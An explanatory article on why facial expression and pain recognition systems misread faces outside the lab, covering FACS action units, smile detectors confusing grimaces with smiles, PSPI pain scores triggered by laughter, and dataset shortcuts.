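# Why facial expression recognition is hard outside the lab: the role of context in interpreting facial displays

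## How faces are measured and what recognition systems claim to read

Facial expression recognition is the automatic analysis of faces in photographs or video to infer what they express. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris et al., 2026), a survey of 167 studies, lists uses including monitoring drivers for stress and drowsiness, pain assessment, teaching, advertising, surveillance and lie detection.

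Most of these uses lie outside the laboratory, where faces are harder to interpret. People make the same facial movements in different emotional states. Someone who is laughing, lifting a heavy box or pulling out a splinter may narrow the eyes and bare the teeth in similar ways. Observers usually tell these cases apart with the help of context, which is everything beyond the face that bears on its meaning: the body, the scene, events before and after, speech, other people and culture. The word "expression" assumes that a face expresses something, so a more neutral term is "facial display", which means a visible configuration or movement of the face, described without saying what it means.

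### The Facial Action Coding System

The standard vocabulary for facial displays is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a manual that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. They built on a catalogue by the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö. FACS divides facial movement into numbered action units (AUs), each a visible movement produced by one muscle or by several acting together. A trained coder notes which AUs are present in each frame of a video and can grade each AU from A (a trace) to E (the maximum). Nine units are enough to describe most smiles and grimaces.

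| Unit | FACS name | What a viewer sees | Main muscle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU4 | Brow lowerer | Brows move down and together | Corrugator supercilii |
| AU6 | Cheek raiser | Cheeks lift, skin bunches beside the eyes | Orbicularis oculi, outer part |
| AU7 | Lid tightener | Eyelids narrow | Orbicularis oculi, inner part |
| AU9 | Nose wrinkler | Skin creases along the nose | Levator labii superioris alaeque nasi |
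| AU10 | Upper lip raiser | Upper lip rises | Levator labii superioris |
| AU12 | Lip corner puller | Lip corners move up and back | Zygomaticus major |
| AU20 | Lip stretcher | Lip corners move sideways | Risorius, with platysma |
| AU25 | Lips part | Mouth opens slightly | Several, or relaxation |
| AU43 | Eyes closed | Lids shut | Relaxation of the lid-raising muscle |

A smile contains AU12, and a broad one often adds AU6 and AU25. A grimace is a display of pain, strain or displeasure in which the face tightens and the mouth often widens. It may combine AU4, AU6 and AU7 with AU9 or AU10, a stretched or open mouth and closed eyes. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a published list of proposed displays in which happiness is 6+7+12+25+26 and pain is 4+6+7+9 plus four units around the chin and lips. Both contain AU6 and AU7, the two units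 that narrow the eyes. A laugh therefore differs from a grimace mostly in the brow, the nose and the direction in which the lip corners move, and a smile detector that relies on a wide mouth and visible teeth can easily miss all of these differences.

FACS describes facial movements without interpreting them. A coder who writes "AU4" records a lowered brow, not anger. This distinction is useful because people also lower their brows when they are puzzled. However, coders train for many weeks, and Barrett and colleagues judged that coding the large collections of everyday images by hand would take decades.

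By 2016, software agreed with expert coders more than 90 percent of the time on posed faces that were well lit and turned to the camera. But in a 2017 contest using everyday images, 38 programs trained on a million images scored below 83 percent accuracy and below 0.65 on F1, a measure from zero to one that penalises both missed and false detections. F1 is more informative here because most AUs are absent from most pictures, so a program that never reports them can still score high on accuracy. Developers have since moved to deep neural networks and larger training sets. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit that pools several datasets for most of its functions and outperforms earlier open toolkits in tests across 28 datasets.

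### Movement, perceived emotion and felt emotion

The outputs of the OpenAHBU toolkit range from facial movements that a camera can record to states and traits that nobody can see. They include AUs, expression labels, estimates of valence (how positive or negative a state is), arousal and pain, and scores for depression and personality.

An emotion recognition system may estimate any of three things. The first is facial movement, and the standard for judging it is a FACS coder's scoring. The second is perceived emotion, or what observers say the person feels, which researchers usually measure with annotators' labels. The third is felt emotion, or what the person experiences, which they usually measure with self-report.

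A program can be right about facial movement and perceived emotion but wrong about felt emotion, as an invented example shows. A man carrying a wardrobe upstairs traps his hand against the banister. A camera records his face with the cheeks raised, eyelids tight, lip corners drawn up and back, and lips apart. A program outputs AU6, AU7, AU12 and AU25 and adds the label "happy". A FACS coder finds the same four units, which confirms the movement. Eight of ten strangers who see only the face also choose "happy", so the label matches perceived emotion. But the man reports pain and no pleasure, so the label is wrong about what he felt. If the program had output "pain", it would have been right about his feeling, but a developer who scores programs against annotators would have counted an error.

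Georgiou and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They use "facial expression recognition" only for what the face displays and "facial affect recognition" for inferring a hidden state such as felt emotion or pain. The form of a system's output does not show which of the two the system is doing. A valence score of 0.6, for example, can describe either how a face looks or how a person feels.

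Psychologists have also mixed up the targets. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, point out that most studies of emotion "recognition" tested whether participants chose the expected word for a posed photograph. There is no felt emotion to check the answer against, so the score measures agreement among observers. Agreement is weak evidence of felt emotion, since even emoticons can produce plenty of it. Yet *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* (2026) notes that researchers usually validate collections of face photographs this way, counting a face as an expression of anger if most people label it "angry".

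Viewers do not always agree on which emotion a face shows, either. For the dataset *Chehre* (2026), 1,242 participants at one North American university chose the label that best fitted each of a set of expression videos. Their agreement was only 0.305, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Since the participants shared a university and were similar in age, a more varied group might well agree even less.

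Felt emotion is even harder to measure. People may misremember a feeling, lack a word for it or be unaware of it. Researchers still rely on self-report because no bodily measure does better. According to Barrett and colleagues, neither changes in the heart and skin nor patterns of brain activity consistently distinguish one emotion from another across studies.

*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) illustrates the difference between the two kinds of emotion. It tested a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, on describing the emotions of people working with a robot. The model's descriptions matched those of outside observers closely, with a semantic similarity of 0.860, and matched people's own reports less well, at 0.693. The two figures come from separate studies. The participants also reported their feelings only after the robot had finished handing over an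 object, so faulty memory may account for part of the gap.

### From photograph to label

Most recognition systems process an image in four steps. They find the face, crop it, extract features and assign a label.

*Faces or Models?* (2026) describes typical early steps, which it applied to 2,052 studio photographs of 171 adults. A detector locates the face. Software then rotates the picture until the eyes are level, crops it to a square around the face and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. Feature extraction turns that square into numbers. Engineers designed the features by hand in older systems, for instance by counting edge directions in each patch of skin, but in current systems a neural network learns them from labelled examples. The last stage scores each available label and picks the highest, commonly from a list of seven: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral.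 For video, a program first samples a few frames, often 8 or 16, from a clip a few seconds long.

One program may produce several kinds of output from the same cropped face image. *OpenFace 3.0* (2025), an open-source toolkit that runs on live webcam video and requires no expertise in computer vision, passes each face through a shared network and then through separate branches for AUs, eight expression labels and gaze direction. The expression labels reproduce annotators' judgments, but on a screen they look as factual as the AU branch's measurements of movement.

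Recognition systems crop images to the face to remove irrelevant information. *Improving Facial Emotion Recognition through Dataset Merging and Balanced Training Strategies* (2026) says that face detection aims to find the face and eliminate "background data". *A Survey on Facial Expression Recognition of Static and Dynamic Emotions* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) lists complex backgrounds, lighting and head position among the variables irrelevant to expression. Cropping makes engineering sense because a network given the whole picture may learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the labels in a dataset but does not indicate the person's state. For example, if most of the pictures labelled happy contain birthday cakes, the network can score well by detecting cakes.

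But cropping out the background also removes much of the context before any inference begins, and no later stage can restore it. The system is left with context-free recognition, meaning recognition from the face alone. In *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* (2015), the psychologist James Russell prints a close-up of a face that fits the standard description of surprise. The uncropped photograph shows the basketball player LeBron James looking up at the hoop, which is unlikely to have surprised him.

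Keeping the whole photograph would restore only some of the relevant context. Barrett and colleagues list several kinds: the situation (work, school, home), who else is present, what happened a moment earlier, the person's bodily condition (such as hunger or lack of sleep), the person's memories and evaluations, individual differences, and culture. A wide shot can show the hoop and the other players, but not what happened in the previous minute, what was said, or whether the player slept badly.

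### Posed, elicited and spontaneous displays

What a system learns also depends on how its training faces came about. Posed displays are ones that people make on request. Elicited displays are reactions to something an experimenter provides, such as a film clip. Spontaneous displays occur in ordinary life. (Usage varies: Dawel and colleagues call the laboratory reactions "spontaneous" and the everyday ones "naturalistic".)

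Posed photographs dominated the field for decades. Two-thirds of the studies of face perception in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020 used pictures from just four sources, nearly all of them posed. Some photographers asked people to show a named emotion. Others told them how to move their facial muscles, for example to wrinkle the nose and let the lips part, without mentioning disgust. Both methods tend to produce exaggerated expressions that look alike. Dawel and colleagues had 16 people rate each picture in a large sample for genuineness. The average rating fell on the "fake" side for about 68 percent of the angry faces, 72 percent of the disgusted ones and 60 percent of the fearful ones, but for only 7 percent of the happy ones.

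Whether a study uses posed or elicited faces can reverse its finding. Dawel and colleagues recount a study from the late 1970s in which people with paranoid schizophrenia were worse than healthy participants at judging from posed faces whether someone was expecting an electric shock, but better at judging this from elicited faces.

With elicited displays, the experimenter knows the stimulus and can ask participants how they felt. The stimulus alone doesn't reliably show what they felt, because people react differently to the same film. Spontaneous displays, which include polite smiles, are closest to what a deployed system will process, but often nobody knows what the person was feeling.

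Most developers now train their systems on datasets "in the wild", meaning images from uncontrolled settings. AffectNet, one of the largest, holds about a million pictures gathered from the internet with 1,250 emotion-related search terms in six languages. The term "in the wild" describes only the recording conditions, so the expressions may still be posed. Wang and colleagues mark these datasets as mixtures of posed and unposed displays, and several of the video collections consist of clips of actors in films and television series. The labels are added afterwards, so Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) conclude in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems* that one cannot be certain whether a person in such a dataset experienced the emotion on the label. A system trained on these labels learns to identify perceived emotion, even if its developer describes the output differently.

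### Poor images and ambiguous meaning

Two difficulties arise outside the laboratory. First, the image may be poor because the head is turned away, a hand or a mask covers the mouth, the light is uneven, or the picture is blurred or small. Second, even in a clear image, the display may fit more than one state. Jamróz and colleagues give the example of a face that could show surprise or fear depending on the context, which annotators looking at a single picture do not have.

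Published test results tend to mix the two. A common check is the cross-dataset test, which applies a system to data collected differently from its training data. Jamróz and colleagues ran such tests on three leading networks. POSTER++, trained on the RAF-DB dataset, correctly labelled 92 percent of that dataset's test images, but 49 percent of the images from AffectNet and 52 percent of those from a third dataset, ExpW. Differences in image quality and labelling may each explain some of the drop. Separate teams annotated each dataset by their own conventions, and one team might have called a face surprised where another called it fearful. The percentages alone do not show how much each factor contributes.

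Higher resolution, better lighting and methods that correct for head angle help a program measure movement, but they don't resolve ambiguity about what the movement means. A studio camera on the staircase would have recorded the wardrobe carrier's AU6 and AU12 without error, but the eight strangers would still have called him happy.

### Reliability, specificity and the likelihood ratio

Two probabilities describe how a facial display relates to a state. Reliability is how often the display occurs when the state is present, and specificity is how often the display is absent when the state is absent. Both assume the state is known, but a recognition system has to infer it from the face, which Barrett and colleagues call a reverse inference.

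The likelihood ratio connects the two directions. It is how many times more probable a display is in one state than in another. When the comparison is between a state and its absence,

likelihood ratio = reliability ÷ (1 − specificity).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people smile in 60 percent of happy moments and in 20 percent of all other moments. Reliability is 0.6, specificity is 0.8 and the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. Multiplying the odds that someone is happy by this ratio gives the odds after seeing them smile. At a wedding where 80 percent of moments are happy, a smile raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1, or about 92 percent. In a clinic where patients do painful exercises and only 10 percent of moments are happy, a smile raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. A program that labels every smile "happy" would therefore be wrong about three out of four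 smiles in the clinic.

Context can also change the ratio itself. Russell cites a 1979 study of bowlers, who rarely smiled when they were happy but not interacting with anyone. Smiles may therefore accompany happiness less reliably when a person is alone at a laptop than when they are in company.

Measured reliability is low. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, published in 2021, cites a meta-analysis in which the predicted display appeared in about 22 percent of episodes of the corresponding emotion. By the convention that Barrett and colleagues follow, 20 to 39 percent is weak support for a link, 40 to 69 percent moderate and 70 to 90 percent strong. A display with low reliability can still be informative if it has high specificity, meaning that it rarely appears without the emotion. One that appeared in 22 percent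 of angry moments and 2 percent of others would have a likelihood ratio of 11, making it good evidence of anger, but if it appeared in 22 percent of both, the ratio would be 1 and it would provide no evidence either way. Few studies have measured specificity, and the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues found neither reliability nor specificity strong enough to diagnose an emotion from the face.

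### Two views of why displays vary

Researchers agree that facial displays of emotion vary but disagree about why. The basic-emotion view, which owes most to Ekman, holds that each of a small number of emotions tends to produce its own characteristic display, and that departures from it come from separate influences, such as deliberate control, differences in facial muscles, or display rules (social norms about what one may show). Barrett and Russell, who hold different forms of the other view, treat variation as normal. They argue that angry people scowl, smile or keep still depending on the situation, that people also scowl when they concentrate, and that the situation helps give the movement its meaning.

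Russell objects that defenders of the basic-emotion view can use display rules to explain away any contrary evidence unless they specify the rules in advance. Once they do, their view predicts that the likelihood ratio of a scowl for anger should stay high across settings after display rules are taken into account. If meaning depends on context, the ratio should change with the setting, and a system given only a cropped face cannot determine which ratio applies.

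## Early smile detectors and the confusion of smiles with grimaces

Smile detection was an early test of how well a system that receives only a cropped face could work outside the laboratory. In the 2000s, camera makers began selling cameras with a "smile shutter", which takes the picture when the subject smiles. *Towards Practical Smile Detection* (Whitehill, Littlewort and colleagues, 2009) showed that programs with near-perfect laboratory scores did much worse on ordinary photographs, even though the task looks easy, with only two possible answers and a subject who usually faces the camera. This work became the basis for the first smile detector in a commercial digital camera.

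### From laboratory faces to web photographs

Whitehill and colleagues first tried a very simple program. They shrank each face to 8 by 8 pixels and applied linear regression, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. A high total meant "smile". The program reached 97 percent accuracy on Cohn-Kanade DFAT, a standard set of posed laboratory images, but 72 percent on a large collection of faces from the web.

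In 2006 the same laboratory had published a more sophisticated system. It combined Gabor filters, which respond to edges of a given width and direction, with a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between classes of examples. The system worked well in laboratory demonstrations and scored nearly 98 percent at separating smiles from other faces in two public datasets, but its accuracy also fell on web photographs, to 85 percent.

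The team's web photographs came from GENKI, a dataset it built to resemble the pictures camera owners take. GENKI contains about 63,000 pictures of almost as many different people, taken indoors and outdoors by ordinary photographers and posted on personal web pages. Labellers called 45 percent of the faces "happy", 26 percent "not happy" and 29 percent "unclear".

The team left about 20,000 unclear faces out of training and testing. They also dropped faces that their automatic face detector could not find. That left 17,822 smiles and 7,782 non-smiles, or about 41 percent of the original collection. The GENKI scores therefore cover only faces that people found easy to classify, whereas a camera in use also captures unclear ones.

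Answering "smile" to every remaining GENKI face would be right 70 percent of the time, and answering "no smile" to every DFAT image would be right 89 percent of the time. If the simple program's 97 and 72 percent are plain shares of correct answers, what it learned from the laboratory images barely helped it with web photographs.

In their main experiments, Whitehill and colleagues measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often written A′ or AUROC), which does not depend on these proportions. A′ is the probability that the program scores a randomly chosen smile higher than a randomly chosen non-smile, so guessing gives 50 percent and perfect separation gives 100. It does not measure how many false alarms a camera would produce, because that depends on how high the manufacturer sets the threshold for a smile.

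The team then trained the same type of program on 949 images from either dataset and tested it on both.

| Training images | A′ on GENKI (web) | A′ on DFAT (laboratory) |
|---|---|---|
| GENKI | 95.1 | 98.4 |
| DFAT | 84.9 | 100 |

The program trained on web photographs did about as well on DFAT's laboratory images as the one trained in the laboratory. It scored 98.4, while the program trained on 80 percent of the DFAT images scored 100 on the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. On web photographs, the laboratory-trained program did worse than the web-trained one. Both programs had about the same number of training images, so the advantage came from the variety of the web photographs. DFAT shows only 97 people, all under controlled lighting.

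With 20,000 training images, the best detector reached 96.4 on GENKI with automatic eye location and 98.0 when people marked the eyes by hand. The laboratory had earlier concluded from controlled images that precise eye location was unnecessary, but results on the web photographs overturned that conclusion too. In a small pilot study, smile detection also varied with skin colour, scoring 97.5 percent on white faces and 90 percent on black faces.

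Deep networks have since replaced these methods, but their accuracy still falls when the test images come from a different dataset than the training images, as in tests by Jamróz and colleagues.

*Developing a Practical Smile Detector*, an earlier draft of the smile paper by Whitehill, Littlewort and colleagues, includes a small test on ambiguous displays. A robot with a camera recorded toddlers aged 18 to 24 months in a classroom, and five people labelled 188 of the faces. The labellers disagreed with one another on many of them. Across all 188, agreement between people was 76.2 on the A′ scale, and agreement between the detector and people was 84.0. On faces where the other labellers all agreed, both figures rose to about 94.

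### What a smile shares with a grimace

An A′ score groups all non-smiles together, so it does not show which of them a program mistakes for smiles. Grimaces are likely candidates because they can share the most visible features of a broad smile. In its instructions for *Smile Shutter*, Sony advises people to keep their eyes narrowed and give "a clear smile with an open mouth", and adds that smiles are easier to detect when the teeth show. A grimace of pain may also combine narrowed eyes, an open mouth and visible teeth.

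These instructions do not prove that the camera would have photographed a grimace. In 2008 the magazine *Consumer Reports* tried one of Sony's cameras on several kinds of face. Davis reported in *Say Cheese Or Else! Can Sony Really Detect Smiles?* that the camera rejected frowns, puckered lips, closed-mouth smiles and partial smiles, as well as the Mona Lisa and a drawing of Charlie Brown. Davis mentions no test with a grimace, and the rejected faces all lacked the wide, toothy mouth that a grimace can share with a laugh.

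FACS makes the overlap easier to see. The table compares typical forms of three displays, though real faces vary.

| Part of the face | Broad smile or laugh | Fearful lip stretch | Pain grimace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brows | Little change | Raised and drawn together (AU1, AU2, AU4) | Lowered (AU4) |
| Eyes | Narrowed (AU6, sometimes AU7) | Upper lids raised (AU5), lids tense (AU7) | Narrowed or shut (AU6, AU7, AU43) |
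| Nose and upper lip | Little change | Little change | Nose wrinkled or lip raised (AU9, AU10) |
| Lip corners | Up and back (AU12) | Sideways (AU20) | Sometimes AU12 or AU20 |
| Mouth opening | Often open (AU25, AU26) | Often open (AU25, AU26) | Often open (AU25 to AU27) |

All three displays can widen the mouth and show the teeth, and they differ only slightly in the brows, the nose and the path of the lip corners. The main experiments by Whitehill and colleagues used faces only 24 pixels wide. At that size, a lowered brow may shift by about a pixel, while a row of teeth makes a bright band across the mouth.

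Software of the period also poorly measured the movements that distinguish grimaces from smiles. *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions Displayed During Posed and Genuine Pain* (Littlewort, Bartlett and Lee, 2009) reports A′ scores for 20 automatic detectors of facial actions. On posed faces, the detectors for AU4 (brow lowering), AU12 (the main movement of a smile) and AU20 (the sideways stretch of a frightened mouth) all scored 97 or 98. On spontaneous faces, AU12 still scored 92, but AU4 fell to 73 and AU20 fell to 60, not far above guessing.

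People in pain also pull up their lip corners, so part of the overlap between smiles and grimaces is in the expressions themselves. *Smiling in Pain* (2013) reports that contraction of the zygomatic major, the muscle that produces AU12, is among the most frequently reported facial movements during pain, in both experiments and clinics. *Survey on Pain Detection Using Machine Learning Models* (2025) also describes an expanded list of pain-related action units that includes AU12 and AU20.

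A smile detector can therefore go wrong in two ways. It may mistake a raised upper lip or a sideways stretch for AU12, which is a measurement error. Or it may correctly detect AU12 in someone who is in pain or smiling from frustration, which misleads anyone who takes "smile" to mean "happy".

### Bared teeth counted as smiles

Whitehill and colleagues measured one such error in the draft version of their study. They ran their detector on 2,906 FACS-coded laboratory images and calculated which AUs best predicted its output. AU12 was the best predictor, as it should be for a smile detector. AU10, the raising of the upper lip, was second, with a correlation of 0.18. AU10 exposes the teeth, as a smile does, but gives viewers a strong impression of disgust.

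The team then found several images with AU10 that the detector had wrongly labelled as smiles. In some image sequences, the smile score increased as the upper lip rose, even though most people would have thought the face looked less and less like a smile.

They traced the problem to the training photographs. People post many pictures of themselves smiling and few looking disgusted, so GENKI has varied lighting but a narrow range of expressions. A detector trained on such a collection can learn to label a face "happy" because its teeth are visible. The laboratory images had uniform lighting but more kinds of expression.

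To find out which parts of the face the detector used, the team ran a further test in which they hid all but a few small patches of each face and recorded which patches led to correct answers. The useful region centred on the mouth, and the area around the eyes made no significant contribution. Human observers had shown a similar pattern in an earlier experiment.

To correct the error, the team added 97 laboratory images containing AU10 to the training set and gave each one a hundred times the normal weight, so that they would still influence training alongside some 20,000 web photographs. The new detector scored 96.2 on GENKI, and its output no longer correlated with AU10. The fix took little work once the developers knew what to look for, but an ordinary test on GENKI would not have revealed the problem because GENKI contained so few faces of this kind.

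The confusion also had limits. Nearly half the non-smiles in DFAT were other posed expressions at their peak, and the rest were neutral. A detector trained on web photographs still ranked the smile above the non-smile in 98.4 percent of pairs. Even if all its errors involved peak expressions, it would have ranked the smile higher in about 96 percent of those pairs. Errors could still have been frequent for one uncommon display, such as a raised upper lip, without lowering the overall score much.

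Whitehill and colleagues gave no separate error rate for fearful faces and did not test the detector on people in pain. We can only infer that it would have mistaken a fearful lip stretch or a pain grimace for a smile, based on the features these expressions share with smiles and the detector's mistake with AU10.

### A pain score that a laugh can reach

Pain detectors have the opposite problem, since a laugh may look like pain. Researchers want to detect pain automatically because infants and people with severe dementia often cannot report it, and because FACS coding is slow. Prkachin and Hammal (2021), in *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*, estimate that coding takes about a hundred times as long as the recording.

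The usual standard for these systems is the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity score (PSPI), which adds up the strengths of facial movements that often accompany pain:

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

"Max" means that only the stronger of the two movements counts. AU43 (closed eyes) is 0 or 1, and the other units run from 0 to 5, so the total ranges from 0 to 16.

Someone laughing with AU12 at 4, AU6 at 3 and the formula's remaining units at 0 would score 0 + max(3, 0) + max(0, 0) + 0 = 3. The strong AU12 does not affect the score because the formula does not include it. A mild grimace with AU4, AU7 and AU9 each at 1 would also score 3.

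A score of 3 can be enough for the highest category of pain. Prkachin and Hammal describe a study by Hammal and Cohn that defined 1 as "trace", 2 as "weak" and 3 or more as "strong". *Siamese and triplet network-based pain expression in robotic avatars* (2024) instead classes 2 and 3 as weak pain and 4 or more as strong. The same laugh would also be classed as strong pain on this scale if the person closed their eyes.

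PSPI is still useful despite this example. Its developers based it on patients with shoulder pain, and a review of 37 studies found that its main movements reliably distinguish pain from no pain. But a comparison with resting faces gives little evidence about the scores that laughter produces. Raised cheeks may be much more likely in pain than at rest, yet no more likely in pain than in amusement. A system trained to predict PSPI will have the same weakness, however accurately it measures the face.

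The data most developers have used make the weakness hard to notice. The UNBC-McMaster Shoulder Pain Expression Archive contains 200 videos of 25 patients moving their affected and unaffected shoulders. By 2019, about 41 percent of the literature on automatic pain assessment from the face had used it. Of its 48,398 frames, 40,149 (83 percent) have a PSPI of 0. These frames show faces without visible pain, but none shows a strong laugh, because raised cheeks would have lifted the score above 0.

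An early result from this archive also fits the finding that people smile in pain. Prkachin and Hammal report that Lucey and colleagues tried to predict pain from a changed set of AUs, which left out two of the PSPI units and included AU12, the main movement in a smile. The new set scored an A′ of 0.77, against 0.78 for PSPI. Several units changed at once, so the result does not isolate AU12's contribution, but it gives no sign that AU12 was evidence against pain in these patients.

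### Pain detectors tested on other expressions

*Real-time pain detection in facial expressions for health robotics* (Dai, Broekens and Truong, 2019) tested pain detectors on live faces. The researchers wanted a robot to detect when a patient with a frozen shoulder was in pain during exercises. They began with about 3,000 frames from the shoulder archive with a PSPI of at least 3 and the same number with a PSPI of 0. The free program OpenFace 2.0 estimated the strength of six AUs in each frame, and they trained a support vector machine to distinguish pain from no pain.

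This detector reached 85 percent accuracy on archive images, close to other published results. When Dai and colleagues tried it live with a laptop camera, it classified every frame with facial movement as pain. The "no pain" faces in the training set were still, so the detector had learned to tell moving faces from motionless ones. They concluded that the high accuracy in many earlier papers probably reflected movement detection too. Their live trial was an informal pilot without error counts, but it is direct evidence that this detector could not distinguish pain from other facial displays.

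They next added 21,000 images from AffectNet, with equal numbers of neutral, happy, sad, surprised, fearful, disgusted and angry faces. The new detector was right only 40 percent of the time when choosing among all eight categories. For pain alone, Dai and colleagues report 88.4 percent, which they call "precision" in one place and "accuracy" in another. If it is precision, 88.4 percent of the faces that the detector labelled as pain really were pain faces, which would mean it had learned a good deal. If it is accuracy, the detector gave the right yes-or-no answer for 88.4 percent of all faces, barely better than the 87.5 percent that a program would score by never reporting pain. In live use the detector seemed more robust than the first version, though the researchers tested it on pain that they acted out themselves.

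Neural networks trained directly on the images scored higher but did worse on live faces. One reached about 97 percent with a different set of emotion pictures, and another reached about 99 percent precision for pain with AffectNet. On live faces, both classified every posed expression, including pain, as "no pain" with about 0.9 confidence. All the pain images came from the same 25 patients, while the emotion images came from thousands of other people. Dai and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned what pain looked like on those particular faces. This is another shortcut, but it caused missed pain instead of false alarms.

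Finally, the researchers tested their best detector, the one that used AUs, on videos of 20 people from BioVid, a dataset of volunteers exposed to painful heat. When a single frame was enough to trigger detection, it classified 56.75 percent of clips with the strongest heat as showing pain, along with 41.5 percent of clips with no heat. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1.4, so a positive result hardly changes the odds that someone is in pain. For the mildest heat, the ratio was about 1. Requiring five consecutive frames reduced both detections and false alarms but left the ratio for the strongest heat at 1.4. Many volunteers kept their eyes closed for most of the recording, whereas the shoulder patients closed theirs only to blink or when in pain.

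Some other early systems were better at distinguishing between competing expressions. Prkachin and Hammal describe a study by Hammal and Kunz in which a program had to choose among pain, six posed emotions and a neutral face. The program, which used changes over time as well as the wrinkles in each frame, was right 84.5 percent of the time and outperformed untrained observers. However, the pain faces were spontaneous reactions to heat, so differences between posed and spontaneous movement may have made the task easier than telling pain from spontaneous laughter or fear.

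In a set of 200 photographs of newborns, one program distinguished reactions to a heel prick from rest, crying, a puff of air and friction on the skin with 88 percent accuracy. This was a harder and more informative test than a comparison with resting faces alone, because a crying face looks much like a face in pain.

Such tests were rare. *Problems of video-based pain detection in patients with dementia* (2017) reports that developers had customised most automatic systems using only people with and without pain, or people with different degrees of it. It recommends adding videos of people who are distressed but not in pain, because observers' checklists for pain and distress overlap heavily.

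### Real pain, faked pain and the value of timing

A single frame doesn't show when a movement began, how long it lasted or how often it recurred. Littlewort and colleagues found that this information helped a program distinguish real pain from faked pain. They filmed 26 university students for a minute in each of three conditions. The students first held a forearm in water at 20 degrees Celsius, then did so again while pretending to be in pain, with instructions to convince an expert, and finally held the arm in painfully cold water at 3 degrees.

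The researchers showed the videos to 170 untrained observers and asked whether the pain in each was real. The observers were right 49.1 percent of the time, no better than chance.

The automatic system first used 20 facial action detectors to score each action in each frame. A second program then learned to separate real from faked pain using these scores, and the researchers always tested it on a student whose videos were not in its training data. The first version cut each video into segments and summarised each action's scores within a segment, using figures such as the median, maximum and range. It achieved an A′ of 0.72. The later version grouped each continuous burst of an action into an "event" and counted the events of different sizes. It picked out the real pain in 88 percent of pairs. Since A′ is also a success rate on pairs, the two results are roughly comparable, and the gain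 shows that duration and repetition carried useful information.

The comparison with people is less even because the program chose between a real and a faked video, while the observers judged each video by itself. Every student in this analysis also faked pain before feeling it, so the order of the conditions may have affected their expressions. A later experiment, by Bartlett and others in 2014, also used cold water and gave a similar result. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* (2026) lists 85 percent accuracy for that experiment's program and 55 percent for trained observers.

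During faked pain, the brow-lowering score rose 2.7 standard deviations above its level in the mild water, far more than in real pain. During real pain, the largest increases were in the parting of the lips (AU25) and the raising of the lip corners (AU12), both at 1.4 standard deviations. These are the main movements of an open-mouthed smile. Earlier studies with human FACS coders had also found AU12 in people with an arm in cold water, so the result is unlikely to be just a measurement error. A camera that relied on the mouth might well have mistaken these students' expressions for smiles, though Littlewort and colleagues did not test a smile detector on them.

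People who pretend to be in pain exaggerate the brow movement that best separates a grimace from a smile, which also casts doubt on tests that use acted pain. The live trials by Dai and colleagues used posed pain, so they may have been easier than a session with a real patient.

Timing can distinguish types of smile as well. Prkachin and Hammal cite work by Ambadar and colleagues in which polite, amused and embarrassed smiles differed in speed, duration and accompanying head movements. A smile shutter that evaluates one frame at a time cannot use these differences.

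### What newer pain detectors do with non-pain faces

Newer detectors achieve high scores on the shoulder archive. *Pain in 3D* (2025) lists published video systems with AUROC values of 0.86 to 0.93 for separating frames with any visible pain from those with none. *ReFace* (2026), which rearranges regions of the face to help a network find the relevant features, outperforms a full-face version on another pain dataset, AI4Pain. Such gains show better recognition of pain within a dataset but do not establish how a system responds to a laugh. Tests across datasets remain uncommon, according to *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning* (2025).

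Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *SynPAIN*, provide a more direct test. They used a commercial image generator to create 5,355 pairs of portraits, each showing the same invented person with a neutral face and an expressive one. About half the expressive faces show pain. The others are talking, laughing or smiling, some with eyes closed or half closed.

The researchers first calculated PSPI scores with FaceReader, a commercial program that detects AUs. The average was 2.9 for neutral faces, 4.3 for non-pain expressions and 6.7 for pain. The neutral score should be close to 0, so the program's absolute values are too high, and the differences between them are more useful. Talking, laughing and smiling raised the score by 1.4 points above neutral, more than a third of the 3.8-point rise that pain produced. Under either of the published thresholds for strong pain, the average talking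 or laughing face would be classed as showing strong pain.

FaceReader also failed to find any face in 12.4 percent of the pain images, compared with 1.9 percent of the non-pain images. For images of Black people in pain, the failure rate was 29.9 percent. Taati and colleagues attribute the failures on pain faces to the scarcity of such faces in public datasets.

They then tested a leading pain detector for older adults, which compares each face with a neutral picture of the same person. This helps the program ignore permanent wrinkles, but a laugh also differs from a neutral face. The detector's AUROC was 0.696, so it gave the pain face a higher score than the non-pain expression in about 70 percent of pairs. A version the researchers trained on the synthetic images reached only 0.720. Two human annotators identified the intended category in 96 and 94 percent of cases.

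Synthetic portraits are an imperfect substitute for patients. An image generator produced them from prompts, some of which included "lowered brow" or "raised cheeks", so they do not record anyone's real feelings. The reference standard is therefore the expression each prompt was meant to produce, which human viewers largely confirmed. The published scores also combine talking, laughing and smiling, so they do not show how often laughs trigger false alarms.

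Taati and colleagues also tested the detector on real recordings of 95 older adults, about half of whom had severe dementia. Only 12.5 percent of the images showed pain. Adding synthetic faces of older people to the training data barely changed the AUROC, which rose from 0.775 to 0.778. Average precision, the share of pain detections that are correct, averaged over different thresholds, rose from 0.345 to 0.369. By that measure, well over half of the detector's pain detections would still be false alarms.

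## People who smile when frustrated

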